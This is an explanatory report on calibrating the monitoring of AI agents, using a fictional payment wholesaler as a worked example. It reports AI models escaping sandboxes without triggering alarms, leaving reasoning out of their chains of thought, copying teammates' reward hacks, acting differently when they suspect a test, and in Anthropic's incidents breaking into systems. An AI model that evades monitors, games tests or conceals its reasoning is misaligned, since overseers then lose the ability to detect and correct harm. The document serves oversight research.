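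Incident reports work poorly for errors that nobody notices. If the stroke software misses a small stroke and the doctor does too, there may be no report. The FDA also warns that reports alone can't show how often a device fails, because many incidents go unreported and the agency often doesn't know how many times people used the device.

### Road transport

California regulators allow automated cars more autonomy after good results, as in aviation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing the cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

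In 2025 the DMV proposed minimum distances for each stage of testing, including 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Roughly one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the United States, so a 50,000-mile test can reveal that a car often brakes for no reason, but is far too short to estimate its rate of fatal crashes.

The DMV long required companies to report how often the automated system disengaged or the safety driver took over during testing. These counts were easy to misread, because a company that tested on quiet roads would report few takeovers, and a cautious safety driver would take over often even in a good car. Crashes are harder to hide, and companies must report them to the DMV within ten days. Since July 2026, police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

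California's treatment of Cruise, then one of the two main driverless taxi companies in San Francisco, shows how the state tightens control. In August 2023, after a crash with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet. That October, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it continue testing with safety drivers. It also accused Cruise of initially withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. The staged permits let the DMV reduce the cars' autonomy without ending all testing.

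Federal rules focus on crashes. Under the version of its reporting order that took effect in June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives companies five days to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment. For driverless systems, less serious crashes with more than $1,000 in property damage go into a monthly report. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched off just before impact. AI incident rules could use a similar window, since an agent may finish its task before the damage appears, though the window for a payment agent would have to last weeks.

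The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so NHTSA can't tell from these reports alone whether a company with 50 crashes is safer than one with five.

### Acceptance sampling as an algorithm

Factories use more mechanical rules to adjust how much they inspect. In acceptance sampling, a buyer checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough faults. The international standard ISO 2859-1 sets the sample sizes and the rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection.

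Suppose the wholesaler uses it to check whether its agent books payments to the right expense account, a common but minor error. Each batch is the 2,000 payments made in a fortnight, and the wholesaler sets the acceptance quality limit, the worst average fault rate it will tolerate, at 1%. Under the usual plan for a batch this size, a clerk checks 125 payments. On normal inspection, the batch passes with up to three faults. Tightened inspection uses the same sample but allows only two. Reduced inspection samples 50 payments.

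The switching rules then work as follows:

1. Start on normal inspection with a score of 0.
2. After each batch on normal inspection, add 3 to the score if the batch would also have passed at the next stricter quality limit, which here means no more than two faults. Otherwise, reset the score to 0. (Plans that allow no faults or only one add 2 for each batch that passes.)
3. If two batches fail within any five in a row on normal inspection, switch to tightened.
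4. On tightened inspection, return to normal after five passes in a row. If five batches fail before that happens, stop accepting batches until the supplier has improved the process.
5. If the score reaches 30, production is steady and the person in charge agrees, switch to reduced inspection.
6. On reduced inspection, return to normal as soon as one batch fails or production becomes irregular.

Here is how the wholesaler's first year might go:

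| Fortnight | Inspection | Faults in sample | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Pass | Score rises to 3 |
| 2 | Normal | 3 | Pass | Score returns to 0 |
| 3 | Normal | 5 | Fail | Score stays at 0 |
| 4 | Normal | 2 | Pass | Score rises to 3 |
| 5 | Normal | 4 | Fail | Second failure in five, so switch to tightened |
| 6 | Tightened | 3 | Fail | First failure on tightened |
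| 7–11 | Tightened | 0 to 2 each | Pass | Five passes, so return to normal with a score of 0 |
| 12–21 | Normal | 0 to 2 each | Pass | Score reaches 30, so switch to reduced |
| 22–24 | Reduced | 0 each | Pass | Stay on reduced |
| 25 | Reduced | 4 | Fail | Return to normal |

Two bad fortnights were enough to tighten inspection, but moving from tightened to reduced inspection took 15 good ones, or 30 weeks. This asymmetry compensates for the weakness of each check. An agent that booked 3% of payments wrongly would still pass normal inspection 48% of the time, but it would have almost no chance of getting the ten good results in a row needed for reduced inspection.

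The method fails for rare, expensive errors. If one payment in 2,000 goes to a fraudster, each fortnight contains about one, and the clerk's sample has only a 6% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, the batch would pass, because one fault is within the limit. The agent could easily qualify for reduced inspection after 20 weeks, by which time about ten fraudulent payments would have cost the wholesaler €60,000. The switching rules work well for deciding how many routine bookings a clerk should check, but they shouldn't decide whether a monitor reads bank transfers.

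### What carries over to AI agents

Under all these systems, past results count only while the product stays much the same. This works well for engines, because an approved design changes slowly and the manufacturer can identify what has changed. For some modified aircraft, the FAA lets the manufacturer limit its special tracking to the changed systems. A business can't limit its checks like this for a new AI model, which can behave differently on every task. The 20 weeks needed to qualify for reduced inspection are also longer than the 3.6 months in which leading agents' time horizons have been doubling, so many businesses would replace the model before they could reduce inspection.

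The FDA's change plans offer a partial solution. The wholesaler could decide in advance that the agent keeps its record when a supplier is added but returns to closer monitoring when it gets a new model or tool. The wholesaler would need the agent's developer to give notice of model updates, or it might keep relying on the previous model's record.

Failures also have to be countable. Pilots notice when an engine stops, no matter how little it has been inspected. But an agent's recorded failure rate falls when its monitor misses more failures, so a rule based on that rate also needs a separate check on the share of failures the monitor catches. Agents have an advantage over medical devices and cars because their logs can show how many tasks they performed, so a business can calculate a rate once it has found the failures.

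Incident data from someone other than the operator would help with this. Trading firms must compare their own records with those of trading venues, brokers and other partners, and hospitals report deaths involving medical devices separately from the manufacturers. AI developers have no comparable system, and victims may not notice an incident, as in Anthropic's test break-ins. Payments are easier to check, because the wholesaler can ask suppliers for weekly statements and compare them with its own records. Halden Paper's first statement after the fraud would have shown an unpaid invoice, weeks before Halden asked for payment.

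Finally, some products, unlike an engine, can behave better because someone is inspecting them. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The EU now also measures emissions on the road. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone programming it to, so a record from obvious tests deserves much less weight than one from random, unannounced checks of ordinary work.

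The trading rules are the most useful precedent for this problem because they assume the people being watched may try to avoid detection. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must run their orders through its own controls, and only the firm may change the limits. A business should apply the same rule to its agents. If the wholesaler's agent could edit the monitor's thresholds or delete its own logs, several years of good results would be poor evidence that it was safe.

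## Whether monitors keep working as agents become more capable

A monitor's recall depends on the agent it watches. If the wholesaler put a stronger model into its payment agent and left the heavy arrangement unchanged, the monitor could start to miss more bad payments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Tests in the second half of 2026 suggest that monitorability is falling in the strongest models.

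### Why a fixed arrangement can weaken

Longer sessions give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that Claude Code's automated check raises at least one false alarm rises from 55% in a session of 200 actions to 98% in one of 1,000. To limit false alarms to one in 20 of these longer sessions, the check could flag only about one harmless action in 20,000, and a check that strict would miss more harmful actions. People can't take over from the monitor either. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), one researcher who analysed the Hugging Face break-in concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

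The monitor also has to understand the work it checks. The wholesaler's small model can detect that an account number came from an email, but if a stronger agent began rewriting the payment software, the small model might miss a line of code that misdirects one payment in fifty.

Chain of thought helps here because the agent may write down what the code is for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it as potentially far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on one set of 263 monitoring tests, with false alarms held to 1.5%. GPT-5.5 and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra both caught 99% of sabotage when they could read the agent's reasoning. With actions alone, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and Astra 54%, so using a stronger monitor did not make up for the missing reasoning.

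*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor may fail to do. If each condition held in 98% of cases, independently of the others, recall would be about 90%. If each held in 90% of cases, recall would be 59%, so small declines across several conditions can together reduce recall substantially.

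### AISI's tests

AISI tests leading models before their release. In May 2026 it published AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures:

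| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written steps | Take a strong student about 6 minutes | Take about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (an unnamed model) |
| Leaving specified content out of written reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, but rarely across tens of thousands of words |

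The times in the first row measure how hard the problems are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a broader mix of tasks, putting Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes and GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved so much of the test suite that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate would be hours. Before Astra, the same line of research had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

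In the sandbox test, AISI asked the models to try to leave a restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The 45% rate of unnoticed escapes counts only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 made an attempt. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. When an escape required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt. The test is good evidence that monitoring actions alone has become less effective, but it provides little evidence about how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use.

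Recent models also notice tests. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor's recall in such tests may therefore not carry over to real work. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor, which leaves the monitor with less to read.

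### Why models write down less of their reasoning

OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to show less of its reasoning, Axios reports. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, gives the best explanation of how this could happen by accident. The explanation concerns a model's ability to solve problems without written steps and its ability to control what its written steps contain.

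Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, affects how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down. Wang and colleagues found that models that predicted text better after pretraining, as measured by lower perplexity, could do more this way, and that some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, could increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can leave its reasoning out of its text may still write it down. Even so, they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

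If they are right, this form of monitoring weakens as models improve, because every developer tries to lower perplexity to make models better at almost everything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish it for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The post also mentions reports that Astra has a looped design, in which text passes through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes each word.

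A single company has little incentive to give up such gains. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models were.

Reassuring results can become outdated quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, which it called good news, and that their control declined with more training after pretraining. By September, according to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at similar lengths of reasoning. Two months later, Wang and colleagues found that training after pretraining can increase control.

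The decline also appears when nobody asks the model to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did, even in standard tests. The Stack reports that AISI, in an independent review, also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

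Businesses increasingly run agents in teams that build on one another's work, and a monitor that reads one session at a time may misjudge a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, usually labelled accepted or rejected.

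For GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, the results depended heavily on what an agent had seen:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, while working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

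The 34% is hard to interpret alone, because in another experiment, when agents' instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone's work. But elsewhere most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. The choice of model also matters, as Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

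Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results suggest that a company monitoring a team of agents should test them together, since testing them alone would have put the cheating rate at 7%. They also suggest that after finding one cheat, the company should next check the agents that had read the same work. At the rates found in the networks, checking 50 agents with a cheating neighbour would uncover about 22 cheats, compared with one from checking 50 other agents.

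A missed cheat also does more harm in a team, because other agents may copy it. Suppose 5 of 16 agents cheat in the first round and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each cheat. There is a 41% chance that the reviewer accepts at least one. This favours blocking monitoring over searching the records that evening. Vaid's experiments with warnings also support this. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, but 82% did so if it was already recorded as accepted.

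A cheat left in the shared record can lead other agents to cheat even after the agent that wrote it is stopped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record. Restarting the agents that have read the cheat would therefore probably help. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat would also help.

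These results all come from programming tasks with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task. The 94% rate may not hold for payment agents with the chance to copy a fraud.

### Reasons to expect monitors to keep up

Stronger models can also make stronger monitors. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra caught 73% of cases in a test for agents that deliberately underperform, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. In a set of coding tasks, Astra caught all the sabotage and GPT-5.5 caught 90%. Both models had to answer without written reasoning, so a monitor allowed to reason first might do better. The gains are uneven, though, as the actions-only result shows, and a business gets them only if it upgrades its monitor along with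 its agent.

Another reason for optimism is that hard tasks still mostly need written reasoning. With written reasoning and tools, Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week. That is some 60 times longer than the 40 minutes a person needs for the hardest maths Astra can do without writing. The 40-minute figure is for problems Astra solves about half the time. For an 80% success rate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at only about a minute and a half.

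People disagree about how much a model could plan in that time. In the discussion of the estimate, one reader argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking first steps. Another replied that an hour is too short to plan something ambitious and get it past good monitors if AI companies are competent, but doubted that they are. AISI's results so far fit the more hopeful view, since it found monitoring still useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

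However, a model may write out how it did a task without writing why. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the two, and a monitor can detect one without being able to detect the other. The wholesaler's agent might need pages of reasoning to reconcile 200 invoices, but choosing which account to put in the register takes very little. The need for written reasoning therefore protects better against long, complicated sabotage than against one bad step.

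Developers may be able to train some monitorability back in. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This stage improved monitorability in all three research models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It doesn't involve training against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as strong as Astra, or that developers would accept it if it reduced performance.

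OpenAI mainly argues that better behaviour matters more than monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers push it to.

The halving of flags is encouraging but ambiguous, because flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45%. Astra respected limits better than Sol in other OpenAI tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI would need to know the monitor's recall on each model to say how much.

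### A company's newest model watching copies of itself

When OpenAI described its monitor of internal coding agents in March 2026, critics objected that the company's newest model might be monitoring copies of itself, and that a model that had begun to scheme would not report itself. More fundamentally, they argued, companies monitor a model because they don't yet trust it.

An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it, but that its strongest models were still the best monitors on balance. The researcher said the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it, and added that older models also check the same sessions. The researcher expected a plan to fool the monitor to show up in the agent's reasoning, because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control their chains of thought.

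The first part of this reply is still convincing. An agent that breaks rules to finish its own work has no obvious reason to protect another agent when its task is to find broken rules. Vaid's reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But that result comes from ordinary cheating, so it is weak evidence about a model with lasting goals of its own. The argument that models can't control their reasoning is much weaker now, because Astra has much more control over its reasoning than the models OpenAI had in March.

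How much the older models add depends on how often they catch misbehaviour that the newest model misses. Suppose the newest model catches 80% of misbehaviour and an older one catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 92%. If the older model catches only cases that the newest one also catches, together they still catch 80%, and the older model adds only computing costs and false alarms. OpenAI can test this by having its newest model misbehave on purpose and comparing what each monitor misses. A business that buys its agent has an easier option, which is to buy the monitor from a different developer.

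### Standing still as a reduction

Suppose a stronger agent reduces a monitor's recall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the company still monitors every session. The company now catches 60% of harmful sessions, the same share it would have caught with the old agent if it had cut coverage by a third (⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6).

A company that reads 20% of sessions could make up for this by reading 30%. One that already reads everything, as OpenAI nearly does with its internal coding agents, has to change something else, such as using a stronger monitor, adding one that makes different mistakes, or giving the agent less access. OpenAI has also widened its coverage by monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers to find signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power.

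For the wholesaler, the monitor would still be worth running. It would prevent €1.62 in losses per payment instead of €2.43, at a cost of 10 cents. But about 10 of the roughly 25 bad payments a year would get through instead of two or three, adding about €40,000 in losses. The clerk would see the number of real frauds among the alerts fall from about 22 a year to 15 and take that as good news.

The wholesaler has to measure recall again whenever the model changes, to tell whether the agent is behaving better or the monitor is missing more. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own tests, it checked the monitor against cases people had identified by hand and treated the monitor's count of cheats as a minimum. The wholesaler could put 50 forged invoices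 in a test copy of its system before each new model goes live. If the monitor caught 45 with the old model and catches 30 with the new one, the clerk should go back to phoning suppliers about large payments until the monitor improves.

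## What evidence would justify lighter monitoring

After a year with no bad payments found, the wholesaler's finance director asks whether the clerk can stop phoning suppliers. The answer could be based on the agent's record, proof that it is incapable of serious harm, tests of how it tends to behave, or other barriers that would limit the damage.

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Mythos Preview by asking how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Behavioural tests help estimate how often an agent will make an attempt. The agent's abilities, the barriers around it and the monitor affect how often attempts succeed. A company that weakens its monitor makes success more likely, so it needs good evidence that attempts are rare or that something else would stop them.

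### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a share p of its sessions, independently each time, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has no failures in n sessions, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent with 1,000 clean sessions could still be failing about once in every 333 sessions.

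The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. A monitor that reads a random share s of sessions with recall d notices only a share s × d of failures, so the limit becomes

p < 3/(n × s × d).

| Record with no detected failure | Coverage | Recall | Highest plausible failure rate | What that rate would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's 50,000 payments in a year, light arrangement | 5% | 50% | 1 in 417 | 120 bad payments a year |
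| The same payments, heavy arrangement | 100% | 90% | 1 in 15,000 | About 3 bad payments a year |
| 10 million sessions at a large company | 100% | 80% | 1 in 2.7 million | About 37 failures in the next 100 million sessions |

If one payment in 2,000 is bad, as assumed so far, about 25 bad payments would have gone out during the finance director's clean year, and the light arrangement would have had a 53% chance of missing all of them.

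One detected failure weakens a long record less than people might expect. It raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to automated cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Businesses can run agents for millions of sessions in far less time, so agents' records are more useful if the model stays the same for long enough.

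*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. After n clean sessions, the chance of m more is about n/(n + m). The large company's record is equivalent to 8 million clean sessions after allowing for recall, so its chance of getting through the next 100 million without a failure is about 7%. The paper considers aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not establish this, and doubted that other evidence, such as good design practice, could make up the difference.

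A clean record can justify less monitoring where a few failures per million sessions would be tolerable, but not where one failure would be a catastrophe.

### What voids a record

A track record applies to one agent doing one kind of work, and usually stops applying when the model changes. Anthropic counted its experience with earlier models as some evidence that Mythos Preview had no dangerous goals, because it had developed all of these models in broadly similar ways. But it gave this evidence less weight than before, because the gain in capability over Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic stated when its argument would carry over to a new model. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Every company that relies on a track record should set such limits before a new model is waiting for approval.

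New tools and tasks also make an agent's past record less informative. Before the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Their good results on ordinary exercises were little guide to what they would do in that one. The wholesaler would likewise learn little from 50,000 payments to domestic suppliers about how its agent handles payments to foreign ones.

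Some models also behave differently when they expect someone to check. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model cheated much less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and often explained in its reasoning that the test called for restraint. When the instructions warned of a check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. A clean record under announced monitoring would not justify lighter monitoring of that model.

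Anthropic acknowledged in April that a model could, in principle, behave well for months because it had decided it couldn't risk getting caught. It thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because they weren't good enough at hiding things to do this without slipping up. That was a fair argument, but it weakens as models become harder to monitor.

Finally, a record provides no evidence about a type of failure if the monitor's recall for it is zero, because the formula then sets no upper limit. Measured recall can also be uncertain. If the wholesaler's monitor catches 45 of 50 forged invoices, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 80%, so the wholesaler should use 0.8 in the formula instead of 0.9.

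Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for further break-ins has the same problem on a larger scale. It found the four known incidents again, but four cases are too few to estimate precisely what share of incidents the search detects. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

### Showing that the agent can't do the harm

An inability argument is a claim that the agent could not cause the harm even if it tried. If the argument is sound, the agent's intentions hardly matter. The argument is most convincing when the agent lacks access, since anyone can check whether the agent has a password, and weaker when the agent only lacks skill.

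Anthropic's assessments of automated research show how the argument that a model poses little risk because it lacks skill can become harder to support as models improve. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk very low, partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the work research requires. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Most of the tests were already too easy for the model, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

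By August, Anthropic was using a more capable internal model called Model 2. The company said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a newer test, models look for the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

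In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When informed reviewers can't agree whether a model has crossed a threshold, the margin is no longer large enough to support an inability argument.

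Such an argument should therefore include an expiry date. Suppose a harmful task takes an expert 40 hours and an agent can manage tasks of 10 hours. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the agent will be able to manage 40-hour tasks in about seven months. The testers must also have tried hard to get the agent's best performance, and have some reason to think it wasn't underperforming on purpose.

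A model's inability to evade oversight without leaving signs matters more than its other inabilities, because other evidence depends on it. Anthropic's August assessment relies heavily on the claim that its models probably can't do this. As thezvi points out, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. In support of the claim, Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name the main weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring when asked to guess them. This is good evidence that they don't know the weaknesses only if they answered honestly.

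The wholesaler can't justify lighter monitoring by arguing that its payment agent is unable to cause harm, because an agent that can make payments can also send money to the wrong account.

### Evidence about the agent's tendencies

Some tests measure a model's tendencies by putting it in situations with an incentive to misbehave and recording what it does. Good results don't automatically justify lighter monitoring. Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models because it was more capable and people let it work more autonomously.

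The rule of three applies to these tests too. If the payment agent resists fraud in 1,000 varied tests, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 150 bad payments a year. The tests also have to be new to the model. The Next Web reported that some evaluations had leaked into training data, citing a review of the August assessment that Anthropic had Mythos 5 write.

A larger problem is that testers look for failures they have thought of. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the behaviour in the break-ins. The company had seen milder forms of it but underestimated what the tendency could lead to. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing after previously calling the practice unethical.

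Once the company knew what to test for, it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. The comparison still suggests progress, but not enough to justify ending monitoring.

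Bad results in such tests should lead to tighter monitoring at once, since they show that the model can behave this way and sometimes does. Good results should carry much less weight as a reason to loosen monitoring, and should count mainly when the tests closely resemble the agent's ordinary work.

### Sandboxes, permissions and reversible actions

Barriers such as sandboxes and permission limits are the best reason to monitor an agent less, because they work whatever the agent intends and people can test them directly. Testing matters because all four of Anthropic's break-ins started in environments that people wrongly believed had no internet access. A business that relies on a sandbox should regularly run a program inside it that tries to get out.

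Multiple barriers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If a sandbox fails one time in 100 and a monitor misses one escape in five, an escape goes unnoticed one time in 500. But if the mistake that opens the sandbox also switches off the monitor, an escape goes unnoticed one time in 100. This type of fault occurred on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where one setting disabled both the classifiers and their logging.

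Reversible actions are a good reason to replace blocking monitoring with offline monitoring, but not to stop monitoring, because someone still has to find a harm before anyone can undo it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal agents separately. According to thezvi's summary, it argues that for most reversible threats, a model would have to plan or try so often that the company would catch it at least once. That argument is reasonable while the current monitoring is in place, but it can't justify reducing that monitoring, because it depends on it. If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. With a tenth of the coverage, that falls to 18%.

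### Less monitoring also means less evidence

A company that cuts monitoring loses some of the evidence that would show the cut was a mistake. Suppose the wholesaler reduces its heavy monitor's coverage from every payment to one in 20. If fraud stays as common as before, the number of frauds the monitor finds drops from about 22 a year to one. The finance director may take this drop as proof that the agent has improved and propose a further cut.

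Part of the remedy is to divide the number of frauds found by coverage times recall. This gives an estimate of the true number, which here is still about 25 (1.1 ÷ 0.045). But the estimate works only if the wholesaler keeps a random sample of payments under the original full review, with the same strong monitor, the same depth and a person reading some of the unflagged cases. A program should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which sessions will be in it.

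The sample should also include steps without a tool call, since an agent could use them to plan or to persuade someone to act on its behalf. thezvi criticises Anthropic for leaving these steps out of its monitoring on the theory that they can't be dangerous.

A company can use the rule of three to estimate how many sessions it must review to catch a rare fault. If its reviews detect 80% of the faulty sessions they cover, it must review about 3,750 sessions to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one session in 1,000. For a fault that affects one session in a million, it must review about 3.75 million.

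Before reducing monitoring, the company can run the lighter arrangement alongside the heavier one on the same sessions and count what the lighter one misses. Running both costs slightly more for a few months, but it gives direct evidence about the effect of the reduction while the heavier monitoring is still in place.

### How Anthropic reread its own record

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August it renamed this category misalignment in high-stakes settings and raised the rating to "low". It attributed the higher rating to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior people at the company argued on both sides.

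Much of the relevant evidence was older than the new rating. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 came before that model's February rating, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The record looked clean in February partly because nobody had read all of it.

The January attack might not have changed the February rating, which concerned much larger harms. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing its own goals or hiding its actions. But if the company had used the rating to justify less monitoring, it would have relied on a record that omitted a serious incident.

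Anthropic also changed its mind about transcripts it had already read, describing the first three incidents as closer to operational failures in July and as misalignment in September. In another transcript, its internal research model stopped attacking a company after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

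thezvi would put the risk at "medium" and notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms. This makes such ratings a poor basis for monitoring rules. A rule that allows lighter monitoring when risk is "very low" depends on a judgment that reasonable people dispute, whereas a rule based on measured recall and a count of failures is easier to check.

### Whether monitoring of irreversible actions should ever be relaxed

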